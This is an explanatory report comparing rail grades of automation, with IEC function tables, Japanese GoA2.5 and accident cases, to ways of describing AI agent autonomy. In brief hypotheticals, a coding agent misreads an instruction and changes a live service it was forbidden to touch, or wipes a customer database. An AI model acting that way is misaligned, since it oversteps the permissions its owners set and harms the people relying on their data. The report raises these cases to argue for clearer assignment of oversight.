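# Rail grades of automation as a model for describing AI agent autonomy

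## What are grades of automation and levels of autonomy for?

A rail grade of automation (GoA) describes how staff and machinery share the work of running a train. The five grades run from GoA0, where a driver does everything by eye, to GoA4, where the train needs no operating staff on board. Levels of autonomy are a newer and less settled classification for AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model to take actions in an environment and carry out a task. A typical scale runs from an agent that a person operates step by step to one that a person only observes.

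Both kinds of scale end in a number, but a rail grade summarizes a list of jobs and who or what is responsible for each. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the standard for metro control systems, drafted its current definition in *Railway applications* (2023). Under that definition, a grade depends on how staff and equipment divide responsibility for a set of "basic functions of train operation". The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) uses the same wording for main lines in its glossary entry *Grade of Automation*.

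### Who and what runs a metro train

A driver sits in the cab and, depending on the grade, either works the controls or mostly watches. An attendant travels on board but does not normally drive. Staff in an operations control centre supervise the whole line.

On the Docklands Light Railway in east London, trains normally run with an attendant and no driver. Transport for London (2020) told a coroner that when a passenger presses an alarm, it sounds on the train and in the control centre but does not apply the brakes. A controller can then speak to the passenger, apply that train's emergency brake remotely, or halt every train in the area. The attendant can also apply the brake, from a panel at any door or from the emergency driving position at the front. If neither acts, the train continues to the next station and stays there until someone has investigated and reset the alarm.

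The rest is the technical system, meaning all the equipment that carries out functions without staff. Much of it is out of passengers' sight. *Automatic Train Control*, a 1976 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that at least 80 per cent of train control equipment was beside the track and in control centres.

The two most relevant parts of the technical system are automatic train protection (ATP), which keeps trains apart and stops a train that exceeds its limits, and automatic train operation (ATO), which drives the train within those limits. In the IEC draft's example, commanding the motors and brakes to keep a train within a margin of a set speed is ordinary control, while commanding the emergency brakes because the train has passed its speed limit is safety-related control. ERA (2024) specifies that on European main lines, ATO can drive a train only where ATP is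 guaranteeing safe movement, while ATP also works with a human driver.

A single run between two stations shows how the pieces fit. Suppose the line is one where a driver still sits in the cab.

The driver checks the platform, closes the doors and then starts the train. In Washington, train doors open automatically, but operators close them by hand after looking out of the cab window, according to WMATA's *Metro and Automatic Train Operation (ATO)*. An instructor on the London Underground told RailStaff, a trade magazine, that drivers now "press two buttons and the train will drive itself". In normal circumstances, a Jubilee line train does not accept an automatic start command while its doors are open, according to a Transport for London investigation report.

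Once under way, the train receives a limit of movement authority from the track, which sets how far it may go. According to Railway Technical's *Automatic Train Control*, the on-board computer then calculates the speed the train must slow to, and by when, and plots this as a braking curve. ATO compares the target speed with the speed measured at the wheels and adjusts the motors and brakes to keep the difference small. ATP checks the train's speed against the curve and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it.

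As the train nears the next station, markers beside the track trigger a programmed stop. In one method that the Office of Technology Assessment described, the first marker starts a profile of speed against distance, and later markers correct that profile for wheels that have slipped or slid. Automatic doors open only after a circuit confirms that the train has stopped at a station. A supervision system at the control centre continuously compares the train's progress with the timetable, and it can hold the train at the platform or slow it down.

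The driver in this story has looked along a platform, shut some doors and pressed a start control. For the rest of the run the driver watched the track and the equipment, which is the pattern that *Automation in Railway*, a conference paper on the changing work of rail staff, describes for this grade. Hand over a few more of those jobs and the grade changes. UITP's *Automated metros*, from the international association of public transport operators, describes the bottom grade, and Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research body, describes the other four:

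- GoA0: a driver runs the vehicle on sight, like a tram in street traffic.
- GoA1: a driver drives by hand while ATP guards against mistakes.
- GoA2: ATO drives and stops the train, and a driver in the cab starts it, watches the track ahead and takes over when something goes wrong.
- GoA3: departure is automatic too, and an attendant on board may work the doors and can take control in an emergency.
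- GoA4: every function of train operation is automatic, emergencies included, and the train needs nobody on board to operate it.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

There is no such agreed vocabulary for AI agents, and even the word "agent" has no agreed definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field and found researchers using the word for systems that call a tool, systems that pursue an objective over many steps, and systems that adapt over time. Companies also define it differently. OpenAI emphasizes that agents accomplish tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use.

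A coding agent fits any of these definitions reasonably well. Its environment is a folder of code and a command line. Its actions are reading and changing files, running tests and, perhaps, deploying the finished program. Three separate facts about it are easy to confuse.

Capability is what the agent is able to do, such as finding the fault in a payments program and writing a repair that passes the tests. Permission, which is independent of capability, is what its owner allows it to do. The owner might let it edit one folder but forbid it to touch the live service. Autonomy is how far its developers or users have set it up to act without a person's involvement. With the same skill and permissions, a coding agent can wait for approval before each edit or work through the night and leave a finished repair for the morning.

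*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the fullest case for separating autonomy from capability. It argues that autonomy is a design decision. To show this, the essay takes one imaginary agent through five levels of autonomy, keeping the model, tools, environment and user's request the same and changing only the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. An agent with excellent benchmark scores has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The reverse case is probably more common. An agent that can only call a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums that nobody checks.

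On railways, too, whether a machine could do a job has long been a separate question from whether the railway has given it that job. In 1976, the Office of Technology Assessment described a circuit that starts a train automatically once its doors are closed and locked. Half a century later, many drivers still press a button to start the train.

The essay treats the range of tools an agent can reach as a matter of "agency" and has no separate term for permission. This vocabulary needs care because access to tools can involve both permission and capability. If the owner of a coding agent removes the password to the live service, the agent loses both the permission and the ability to change it. If the owner leaves the password in place but writes an instruction not to use it, the agent loses only the permission, and can still change the live service if it misreads the instruction. A list of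 the agent's permissions would be the same in both cases.

In the essay, a user can also be another AI agent, so an agent that consulted a second agent at every step would rank low on autonomy even if no person were involved. That is sensible for engineers who build systems out of many agents, but it is a poor basis for a comparison with railways, where the grades depend on what staff do. In this report, autonomy therefore always means acting without a person.

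### What people do with a classification

The rail grades seem useful for this comparison because people outside engineering departments rely on them, starting with buyers. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the current edition of the metro standard, describes functions that transport authorities can put in a request for proposal. The grade determines which functions a supplier must provide, such as detecting trains, and which are optional, such as managing the parking of trains out of service. An authority can then expect two rival bids at the same grade to include at least the same mandatory functions. Someone choosing between two coding agents has much less basis for comparing them. Lassiter and Bent describe the same problem among researchers, who may evaluate systems with very different underlying abilities under one name.

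A grade of automation specifies which functions the equipment must perform, but not how dependable each one must be. IEC leaves that to a risk analysis for each line. The grades are therefore not safety ratings, and a GoA1 railway is not by definition less safe than a GoA4 one. The grades do help regulators show which requirements have been agreed. In ERA's 2024 requirements for main lines, the parts for GoA1 and GoA2 are commonly agreed, and those for GoA3 and GoA4 are included for information while work continues. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes something similar for software, an "autonomy certificate" that an outside body would issue to an agent's developer and that others could use in assessing risk. It is a proposal, with no record of use to judge it by.

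A list of functions helps to assign responsibility. At GoA2 the driver checks that the track ahead is clear, so if the driver is removed from the cab, somebody has to specify who or what does it instead. The coroner who wrote to Transport for London raised almost the same point, asking whether the Docklands railway depended on members of the public to notice a person on the line. Transport for London listed cameras, patrols, alarms and emergency stop buttons, but conceded that in many instances the railway does rely on passengers to raise the alarm. It also judged obstacle detection too immature for reliable use on that network in 2020. Similarly, if a coding agent wipes a customer database, people will want to know who was supposed to check the command before it ran, and they may not be able to work that out from a single level assigned to the whole agent.

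The public usually calls automated trains "driverless", which some readers take to mean that the cab is empty and others that the train has no staff. In June 2021 the British government attached conditions to a funding settlement for Transport for London, and the press announced driverless Tube trains. London Reconnections, a transport news site, checked the wording and found a commitment to make progress towards converting at least one line to GoA3, a term that avoids this ambiguity because it specifies an attendant on every train.

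Passengers care about the difference, or say they do. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes a survey of 519 European passengers who strongly accepted GoA2 and GoA3 and were significantly less willing to accept GoA4. Their worries included safety, reliability, cybersecurity and the absence of staff. A survey measures what people say, and plenty of people board unattended trains every day. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* gives a count from UITP and the consultants Roland Berger: 1,686 km of GoA4 line in 2023, about 9 per cent of the world's metro length. (A shared grade is also what makes such a count possible.)

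Users of AI agents are confused about what they themselves are supposed to do. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response. A label could help these users if it specified when a human needs to act.

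Many published schemes for describing AI agents' autonomy are modeled on the levels of driving automation for cars, which the engineering society SAE International numbers from 0 to 5. These schemes give the whole agent a single level. But a coding agent's work has several parts (planning a change, making it, testing it, releasing it, and undoing it if it goes wrong), and a company can assign each part to a different party. Would a table that lists these functions and names the party responsible for each describe AI agents better than a single number?

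Railways also raise the question of what train attendants can teach us about the people whom companies now place beside AI agents to watch and approve their actions. The Office of Technology Assessment observed in *Automatic Train Control* that "an automated system is not always an unmanned system," because someone had to step in when the equipment failed. The passenger survey suggests a different reason, since the absence of staff was itself one of the things that worried people. A railway may keep an attendant on a train that could run without one because the public, the workforce or the law would not otherwise accept the train. Legitimacy here means that acceptance, which has little to do with what the attendant can do in an emergency.

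## How does the rail standard divide the work between staff and machine?

A rail grade of automation stands for one column of a table. Each row is a function of train operation, and each entry assigns that function to staff or to the technical system.

IEC 62290-1, the first part of the IEC's metro control standard, defines a grade by how responsibility for basic functions is divided between staff and system. The 2014 edition used this definition, and the third edition of April 2025 kept it. A grade does not depend on the skill of the equipment, so it is closer to a description of autonomy than of capability.

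IEC published the list in 2005 in PAS 62267, a pre-standard on the safety of automated metros. A pre-standard is a specification that IEC publishes before it qualifies as a full standard, and IEC warned readers that this one was incomplete. The table below shows the same twelve functions and division of work, with "staff" in place of IEC's "x" and "system" in place of its "S". The last row counts the functions that the system must perform.

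| Group | Function | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe movement | Ensure a safe route | Staff (system controls the points) | System | System | System | System |
| Safe movement | Keep trains safely apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe movement | Ensure a safe speed | Staff | Staff (system partly supervises) | System | System | System |
| Driving | Control acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
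| Watching the track | Prevent collisions with obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Watching the track | Prevent collisions with people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Passenger transfer | Control the passenger doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Passenger transfer | Prevent injuries between cars, or between platform and train | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
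| Passenger transfer | Ensure that it is safe to start | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Operating the train | Put the train into service and take it out | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Operating the train | Supervise the train's condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Emergencies | Diagnose faults, detect fire, smoke and derailment, handle emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff, or both |
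| Count | Functions the system must perform | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 11, plus 1 shared |

### What moves at each step

At GoA0, staff are responsible for every function. A machine may move the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, but staff are still responsible for the route.

At GoA1 the system takes over keeping routes safe and trains a safe distance apart. It protects routes largely through interlocking, which links points and signals so that nobody can set them in an unsafe combination. The driver still accelerates and brakes by hand, following signals beside the track or in the cab. Equipment checks the driver's speed, continuously on some lines and only at intervals on others. The IEC calls this grade "non-automated train operation", although equipment already performs two of the twelve functions.

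At GoA2 the system also ensures a safe speed and controls acceleration and braking. Watching the track stays with the driver.

At GoA3 the system becomes responsible for preventing collisions with obstacles and people. A driver no longer watches the track from the cab, so IEC requires more control and detection equipment than at GoA2. In the 2005 table, staff are still responsible for the doors, the gap between train and platform, deciding whether it is safe to start, and everything to do with the train's condition and emergencies.

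At GoA4, the system takes over five of those functions at once. The exception is emergencies, which the control centre's staff can handle alone or with the system.

Roughly, as the grade of automation rises, the equipment first handles where the trains are, then their speed, then the track ahead, and finally the passengers.

### A grade sets a minimum of automation

According to the note to IEC's 2005 table, S means that the technical system "shall" perform the function, a word that marks a requirement in a standard. An x means that operations staff are responsible for the function, but the note also allows a technical system to perform it.

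A grade sets the minimum that the system must do, so two lines with the same grade can have very different amounts of machinery. A buyer who specifies GoA2 asks for four functions from the system without ruling out more. On the Washington metro, for example, doors open automatically while an operator sits in the cab, and the table allows this at any grade. A railway could add automatic door closing, platform cameras and an obstacle detector to a GoA2 line without changing its grade, provided that staff remained responsible for what those devices did.

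The note also separates doing a job from being responsible for it. In a staff entry, a machine can do the work while a person answers for the result. The transport authority, which runs the railway, remains responsible for safe operation at every grade, so a system entry does not make the machine responsible.

### What later editions changed

In 2009, the IEC replaced the 2005 pre-standard with a full standard, IEC 62267, which keeps the table's twelve functions but changes three entries. At GoA3, controlling the doors, preventing injuries around the train and ensuring safe starting conditions are now marked "X or S", so a railway can assign each to staff or to the system.

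This resolved an inconsistency in the pre-standard. Its table assigned all three functions to staff at GoA3, but its written definition of the grade allowed automatic departure and marked door closing as an "open point".

The change probably concerns responsibility, since an x already allowed equipment to do the work. Under the 2005 table, an attendant on a GoA3 train remained responsible for doors that closed by themselves. The 2009 table lets the railway remove that responsibility from the attendant. As a result, the system at GoA3 is responsible for six to nine functions, depending on the line.

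The separate standard on metro control has changed less in this respect. IEC removed a related concept, the "grade of line", from the 2014 edition of 62290-1. For the 2025 edition, IEC listed three significant technical changes, all concerning equipment around the control system, such as the machine that washes trains, rather than the division of functions between grades.

The second part of that standard has changed more. In it, IEC divides the basic functions into a finer list and marks each item as mandatory or optional at each grade. The 2025 edition has 32 main functions of train operation instead of twelve. "Operating a train" has grown from two functions to eleven, including changing direction, coupling trains and going through the wash. The single row for emergencies has become six functions, with separate ones for a broken rail and for passengers' requests. IEC states that this longer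 list is the reference for the whole series, and that its mandatory and optional markings can differ from those in the summary table in the first part.

Someone buying a metro control system today would therefore work from the long list. The short table, which sets out the structure of the grades, is still the better guide to the idea.

(IEC has also begun to subdivide a grade: in a July 2025 standard for trams and simpler urban railways, IEC uses "GOA1a" for GoA1 lines with only intermittent supervision.)

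### Can the grades work as a scale?

In the 2005 table, the machine performs no functions at GoA0, two at GoA1, four at GoA2 and six at GoA3. At GoA4 it performs 11 and shares one more with staff. The first three steps each add two functions, and the step to GoA4 adds five and part of a sixth.

The grades rank levels of automation but don't measure the distance between them. GoA4 is not twice as automated as GoA2, and moving from GoA3 to GoA4 is a different kind of project from moving from GoA2 to GoA3. Under the 2009 table, the size of the last step also varies. A GoA3 line that has already automated all three passenger-transfer functions has only two more functions to automate, along with the staff's share of emergency handling.

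Counting functions also doesn't measure how much engineering each grade requires. IEB Media (2025), a trade publication, calls the jump from GoA1 to GoA2 an order of magnitude greater than any other because of the complexity and amount of automation involved, yet it is one of the smallest jumps by number of functions. The two are compatible because driving a train smoothly to a precise stop takes much more engineering than you would expect from its share of the count. But the claim still looks too strong. GoA3 requires a railway to run without a driver watching the track, and Transport for London still considered obstacle detection too immature for the Docklands railway in 2020.

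The count also depends on how the list groups functions into rows. The 2005 list puts fire, derailment, diagnosis and evacuation in one row but uses two rows for collisions. Counting the 32 functions of the 2025 list would give different totals for the same trains.

A single number can describe the division of work because the columns are nested, so any function assigned to the system at one grade is also assigned to it at every higher grade. Twelve functions, each assigned to either staff or the system, could be divided in 2^12, or 4,096, ways. Leaving aside the shared entry for emergencies, the 2005 table contains five of them. The functions always pass to the system in the same order, so anyone who knows the grade can fill in the whole column. A railway that gave the system full responsibility for doors and emergencies but still drove its trains by hand would have no grade.

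The 2009 table weakens this property slightly. If a railway can decide each of the three optional entries separately, GoA3 alone covers eight divisions of work, and a reader has to find out which one a given line uses.

The nesting applies to functions but not to equipment. ERA's main-line requirements allow a train to be equipped for a higher grade without being equipped for the lower ones. A train that meets only the GoA4 requirements can run automatically only on a line equipped for GoA4. Some requirements apply only to the lower grades. At GoA1 and GoA2, for example, the driver must be able to switch the on-board ATO equipment on and off, and ATO must disengage if its data about the line do not match the line itself. Neither applies at GoA3 or GoA4, presumably because nobody is in the cab to take over.

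A numbered scale for AI agents would need the same kind of nesting. If some companies automate testing first and others automate release first, no single number can describe both.

### Where the control centre fits

The table divides the work between two parties, staff and system. It does not treat the control centre as a third party, and mentions it in only one of its sixty entries, for emergencies at GoA4.

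One reason is that the IEC counts control-centre operators as operations staff, along with train drivers and platform supervisors. A staff entry does not specify which of them does the job. At GoA1 and GoA2, for instance, the person responsible for a safe departure may be on the train or on the platform. The GoA4 entry is unusual because it gives a location. This is probably because the train need not have any staff on board, so the staff who deal with its emergencies have to be somewhere else.

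Another reason is that the table covers only train operation. A control centre and its computers choose the timetable, regulate the service, monitor traction power and assign crews. The IEC lists these jobs separately, under operation management and supervision. A line can automate much or little of that work without changing grade.

The machine's functions also have locations, but these come later in the design. The third part of IEC's metro control standard allocates functions to the subsystems of the technical system. The grade is the same wherever the designers put the equipment.

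The lone entry for the control centre matters because it shows that GoA4 can still involve people, which readers often miss. "Unattended" refers to the train, and a GoA4 railway can leave its emergencies entirely to people, as long as they work in the control centre. IEC 62267 also has requirements for how control-centre staff monitor an automated line, and an annex on their role in its safety. *Future issues and challenges*, from the French technical encyclopedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur, traces the grades to UITP, with IEC adopting them later, but it goes too far in describing GoA4 as driving without human intervention or supervision.

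### Why protection is separate from driving

The table puts ensuring a safe speed in a different group from controlling acceleration and braking, although the two look like one job to a passenger because both affect the train's speed.

IEC's 2025 list of functions puts "determine permitted speed" under safe movement and "determine operating speed profile" under driving. The permitted speed is the fastest the train may go at a given place, and the operating speed is how fast it should go there to arrive on time and stop at the right spot. Suppose the permitted speed is 100 km/h and the train is running early. The driving system might set the speed to 85 km/h to save energy. If a fault made it set 115 km/h instead, the protection system would intervene, as it would if a human driver went that fast.

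ERA's requirements for European main lines make this separation complete, stating that automatic train operation (ATO) "is not a safety critical system". If a safety requirement comes up while engineers are specifying ATO, they must assign it to another system. This is usually the European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard protection system on those lines, but it can also be the system that controls the train's own equipment. ATO handles punctuality, accurate stopping and energy use, and must calculate the most energy-efficient speed profile that fits the timetable.

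Separating train protection from driving lets engineers concentrate their strictest proof of safety on the protection system, which has a narrower job, and revise the driving software without reopening the whole safety argument. The separation also helps explain the order of the grades. The system keeps trains apart at GoA1, while a person still drives, and starts driving at GoA2. A coding agent lacks this separation if its developers rely on its own judgment to keep it within bounds, because one system then both does the work and enforces the limits.

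However, ETCS supervises only the train's speed and how far it may go. It does not detect a child on the track or a coat caught in a door, so at GoA2 the driver watches for these. ERA applies its rule that ATO is not safety critical to all four of the grades it covers, but its requirements for GoA3 and GoA4 are still provisional. The rule means that watching the track is not ATO's job, but it leaves open which other system should do it when there is no driver.

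### How a missing driver becomes a safety requirement

IEC 62267 deals only with GoA3 and GoA4. It starts from the premise that drivers and other staff on a conventional railway prevent certain accidents. A railway that removes those people has to identify those accidents and decide what will prevent them instead.

IEC 62267-2, a technical report published in 2011 by the standard's working group, goes through the basic functions in the order of the table. For each function, it identifies hazards, their causes, the triggers that turn each hazard into a hazardous situation, and the accident that could follow. It then lists safeguards that could make up for the missing staff, based on experience with automated lines in North America, Europe and Asia.

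Preventing collisions with people is one example. On a line with a driver, a passenger who falls from the platform depends partly on the driver seeing them and braking. On a line without one, the designers need another way to keep people off the track or to stop the train when somebody is on it. The IEC describes several: enclosed platforms, open platforms with detection systems, controlled doors at the platform ends, barriers along the track, and devices that detect intruders.

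Many of the measures on the IEC's list do not copy what the driver did. A wall between the platform and the track, for example, removes most of the need for anyone to keep watch. The list also includes rules for passengers' behavior, rules for checking that the track is clear, and surveillance by staff. A "system" entry in the table can therefore stand for a combination of fences, sensors, rules and people, which is much less automatic than the word suggests. The people can include passengers, as on the Docklands railway.

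The IEC standard lets each railway choose its own safeguards. It sets minimum requirements for the safeguards a railway chooses, but the railway may modify even those if its own analysis justifies the change. A railway may also decide that a risk is tolerable without any safeguard.

IEC does not fix a safety level for each grade, so GoA4 door systems, for example, need not all meet the same target. It gives two reasons. First, a line's shape, surroundings and technical design can create hazards that a generic list does not include. Second, countries judge risk differently. IEC mentions two principles they use, ALARP and GAME. Under ALARP, which is common in Britain, an operator must make a risk as low as reasonably practicable. Under GAME, a French principle, a new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. Two competent authorities could apply these principles to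 the same hazard and reach different answers.

The same reasoning applies to the metro control standard, which also leaves safety levels to each line's risk analysis. IEC cautions that the standard uses phrases such as "safety-related command" without any hazard analysis to support them.

The standards differ on who must agree to the result. Under the 2014 edition of 62290-1, a transport authority decided on its analysis of hazards and risks in agreement with "the authority having jurisdiction". IEC dropped that phrase in 2025, so the sentence now names only the transport authority. The 2009 text of 62267, which covers lines without drivers, requires the railway and its safety regulator to agree on which risks are tolerable and which safeguards are necessary.

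Two GoA4 lines would have identical columns in the table even if one ran through a tunnel with full-height platform doors and the other ran on the surface beside a school. The tunnel line might need little equipment to detect people on the track, while the surface line might need fences, intruder detection and regular patrols, and its operator would have to persuade a regulator that these were enough.

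## What do the grades leave out when trains run in practice?

Trains on the Kashii Line in southern Japan run at a grade of automation that is not in the IEC table. The person in the front cab watches the track and can stop the train but is not licensed to drive it. JR Kyushu, which runs the line, calls this GoA2.5.

### Grades between the grades

The Kashii Line is an ordinary railway with 16 stations and 46 level crossings in 25 km, according to Fukuoka Now's *Automation Test at JR Kyushu Kashii Line*. JTTRI (2025), a Japanese transport research institute, dates the first trials to February 2019. From the end of 2020, JR Kyushu ran automatic trains in public service with a licensed driver on board. GoA2.5 service began on 16 March 2024, according to MLIT, Japan's transport ministry.

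The rules for the new job come from MLIT's *鉄道における自動運転技術検討会 とりまとめ* (2022), an expert panel's report on running ordinary lines without drivers. The attendant presses an emergency stop button on seeing an obstacle, can sound the horn, and leads passengers off the train if necessary. A driver who sees something doubtful ahead can slow down and carry on, but the attendant can only make an emergency stop. MLIT expects this to make trains somewhat less punctual, and warns that attendants may hesitate to press the button. It suggests withholding the key for manual operation to prevent attendants from driving.

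Hiraguri and Fujita's *Introduction of Automatic Train Operation system in JAPAN* (2022) fitted GoA2.5 into a condensed version of the IEC table, which required splitting "staff" into licensed drivers and everyone else. The last column below gives the IEC's own entries for GoA2.

| Group | GoA2 in Japan | GoA2.5 | GoA2 in the IEC table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe movement | System | System | System |
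| Driving | System | System | System |
| Watching the track | Driver | Attendant | Staff |
| Passenger transfer | Driver or conductor | Attendant | Staff |
| Emergencies | Driver or conductor | Attendant or control centre | Staff |

Three entries change in the Japanese version of the table, but none change in the IEC version, which counts drivers, attendants and controllers all as staff. By the IEC table alone, the Kashii Line is a GoA2 railway. JR Kyushu changed what training the person responsible has and which controls they can reach, but the table only shows whether staff or the system is responsible for each function.

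MLIT has a rule for which jobs an attendant may do: the job must not call for difficult judgment, and a mistake must not be able to cause a train collision. If an alarm sounds and the attendant presses a button, that counts as relaying a message. Deciding how hard to brake in order to stop short of a hazard does not, so equipment must do it. (The rule fits awkwardly with watching for obstacles, where a lapse could end with the train hitting a car.)

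The two "system" entries also cover an unusual design. The Kashii Line uses a Japanese form of train protection called ATS, which receives information only when the train passes a beacon. Between beacons, it cannot detect a signal change and does not check the train's speed from a standing start. Hiraguri and Fujita report that ATS makes up over 90 per cent of train protection in Japan, and they expect that replacing it with a continuous system would be hugely expensive. JR Kyushu instead installed driving equipment that also does part of the protecting. On European main lines, by contrast, the rule is that ATO is never safety critical.

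If the attendant misreads a red signal and presses the start button, the train starts moving. In one design that MLIT describes, the driving equipment keeps the train slow enough over the first short stretch to stop before the signal, so the mistake delays the train by a few seconds.

JR Kyushu plans to extend driverless running to parts of two main lines by late 2027, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations*.

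Amsterdam's metro has a different kind of in-between grade, GoA2+. Its trains run at GoA2 along the line, with a driver in the cab, and reverse at GoA4 at the terminus. Line M5 in Bucharest does the same. Here the IEC entries do change during the few minutes of the reversal. Seven functions pass from staff to the system, including watching the track and deciding whether it is safe to start, and the system may share the handling of emergencies. No single grade is therefore correct for the whole line.

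### When the automation fails

When a fault occurs, people may have to take over automated functions at short notice. The IEC table has one row for emergencies, but it does not specify who takes over each of the other eleven functions when the person or system that usually performs it fails.

The Kelana Jaya line in Kuala Lumpur normally runs without drivers. In 2021, the control computer on one of its trains failed, and so did the backup. The railway sent a driver to take the train to the depot. With both computers down, the protection system could no longer track the train, so nothing intervened when the driver set off in the wrong direction. It collided with another train, injuring 213 people.

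Ten years earlier, a power failure had disabled automatic driving and signalling on Line 10 of the Shanghai metro. Staff kept the trains moving by hand, and one ran into another between Yuyuan Garden and Laoximen stations. Counts of the injured range from 284 to 300. Initial investigations found that staff had broken the rules for manual operation.

In both collisions, people had taken over more than the driving. Keeping trains apart is the system's job at every grade from GoA1 upwards, but on these lines staff were doing it without working protection, as they would at GoA0. Two collisions cannot show how often manual working goes wrong, and railways routinely recover from faults by hand. A table of the grades could show who takes over when a system fails if each function had a second entry for its fallback. For Kelana Jaya, the entry for keeping trains apart might read "system, or control-centre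 staff if the system cannot locate a train".

Automation can also fail without handing any task back to people. On the evening of 1 June 2019, an unattended train with 25 passengers left Shin-Sugita station in Yokohama in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, as the Japan Transport Safety Board (2021) reported. Every function was assigned as the GoA4 column specifies. The equipment on the train and beside the track had correctly exchanged the order to change direction. But a wire had broken in the circuit that carried the order to the motors, according to MLIT's *「鉄道における自動運転技術検討会」第３回* (2019). The collision, at 25 km/h, injured 17 passengers.

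For a stopped GoA4 train, MLIT lists three responses:

- If the train can still run automatically, controllers check that it is safe to move and restart it.
- If it can only run by hand, the railway sends a driver, who takes it to the next station.
- If it cannot run at all, staff go out and lead the passengers off.

Serious faults at GoA2.5 also call for a driver, even though someone is already in the cab. A railway that takes drivers off its trains therefore still has to keep some available and practised at driving. Europe's Rail warns that staff who seldom drive lose the skill, and that automation can make rare, serious errors more likely when someone has to step in after a long period of inactivity.

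### Work that has no row

For the same report, a researcher rode with crews on the Iron Ore Line in northern Sweden, where drivers still drive by hand, and recorded what they did. Before departure, the driver walks the length of the train looking for leaks, loose equipment and worn brakes. In autumn, when crushed leaves make the rails slippery, drivers brake earlier. In winter, a driver may climb down and try to clear snow and ice. Drivers also explain delays to passengers and make up lost time when it is safe.

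In the IEC table, braking early on wet leaves is part of controlling the train's speed, which the system takes over at GoA2. Clearing snow has no obvious row, so a designer who worked only from the table could remove the driver without noticing that the snow would no longer be cleared.

Karvonen and colleagues studied the "hidden roles" of Helsinki metro drivers in 2011. Europe's Rail cites their work as quantitative evidence that obstructed tracks, equipment failures and emergencies are frequent and often need human judgment.

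The table also doesn't show how well a person can do one job once the jobs around it have been automated. At GoA2 the driver must watch the track. Yet eye-tracking research described in *Automation in Railway* found that drivers using the European in-cab signalling display looked at it almost continuously and only glanced at the track. That finding concerns the display rather than automatic driving, but ATO on European main lines works with the same signalling system. *Automation in Railway* recommends alternating automatic and manual driving within a shift to limit monotony and fatigue. A Dutch train operator's simulator study, reviewed by Europe's Rail, raised the possibility of restricting automatic driving to set intervals for similar reasons.

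Automating the driver's job can make more work for someone else. Europe's Rail tested this in Utrecht with 26 working railway staff: seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers, who set routes, and six network controllers, who reschedule or cancel trains. On each simulation day, a team ran a stretch of line near Amsterdam under today's conditions, once with delayed trains and once with disruptions such as a broken switch. They then repeated both scenarios with every train at GoA2 and rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

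With delayed trains, the traffic controllers' average rating rose from 2.8 to 3.6 and the network controllers' from 2.2 to 3.3, while the drivers' hardly changed. In the disruption scenario, the difference was not statistically significant. The order of the sessions probably made any increase harder to detect, since participants said the GoA2 runs were easier because they already knew the scenarios. But the groups were small, and the simulated traffic management software could not detect conflicts between trains. Europe's Rail attributes the extra work to a poor match between that software and the information from ATO, so better software might remove some of it.

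The extra work does not show in the IEC table, which covers only train operation.

At GoA3 and GoA4, railways may also create a job that does not exist today. *Automation in Railway* describes a prototype workplace for a remote train operator, who sits in a control centre and looks after all the trains in an area. If an automatic train stops for animals on the track, for example, the operator receives a request to take over. The operator watches live video from the front of the train, drives the train remotely if necessary, and returns it to automatic operation once the animals have gone.

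Someone who waits all day for such requests faces the same monotony as a driver at GoA2. The paper's suggestions include giving the operator some of the dispatcher's work, or some manual driving when nothing is wrong. Another idea is the "train attendant plus", an attendant on a GoA3 train who drives it from a tablet during a disruption. The IEC table still lists driving as a system function in all of these arrangements, because the entry describes normal running.

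### The conditions that a grade assumes

The grade at which a train runs can change with the weather. Metro drivers in Mexico City are supposed to switch off automatic operation when it rains, because trains then have to run more slowly. In May 2015, during heavy rain and hail, a driver on Line 5 left automatic operation on despite an instruction to turn it off. The train ran into another at Oceanía station at 31.8 km/h, about twice the usual speed for arriving at a platform, and twelve people were injured.

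Driverless operation also depends on how the railway is built. Japan's existing driverless lines have platform-edge doors and no level crossings. Many have a walkway between the tracks for staff to reach a stopped train. MLIT lists the added hazards on an ordinary line: people and cars at level crossings, vehicles running off a nearby road, loads falling from lorries, rocks and fallen trees. Stations on ordinary lines are also further apart, and a train may stop in a tunnel or on a bridge where passengers cannot easily get off. The trains' steel wheels grip less well than the rubber tyres used on many of the driverless lines.

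MLIT rejects the driver's eyesight as the standard a camera must meet, partly because Japanese railway law does not require drivers to look for obstacles. Drivers have instruments and a timetable to check, and a train can take several hundred metres to stop, often further than the driver can usefully see. The law relies instead on keeping people off the track, though drivers who notice something brake as a matter of practice. The panel describes this braking as self-defence, citing the Civil Code. IEC's table makes staff responsible for preventing collisions at GoA2, but in Japan this is closer to a custom than a legal duty.

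MLIT has no measure of the driver's performance to copy, so it requires the whole line to be at least as safe as it was before, or as safe as a comparable existing line. It describes four kinds of route that could run at GoA3 or GoA4, two of which have level crossings. On one of these two, trains run at up to about 120 km/h, and the railway needs fences, platform gates, obstacle detectors at crossings, and a train body that absorbs impacts. On the other, trains run at no more than about 40 km/h and enter stations at 10 km/h or less, and the railway can do without most of the fences and the platform gates.

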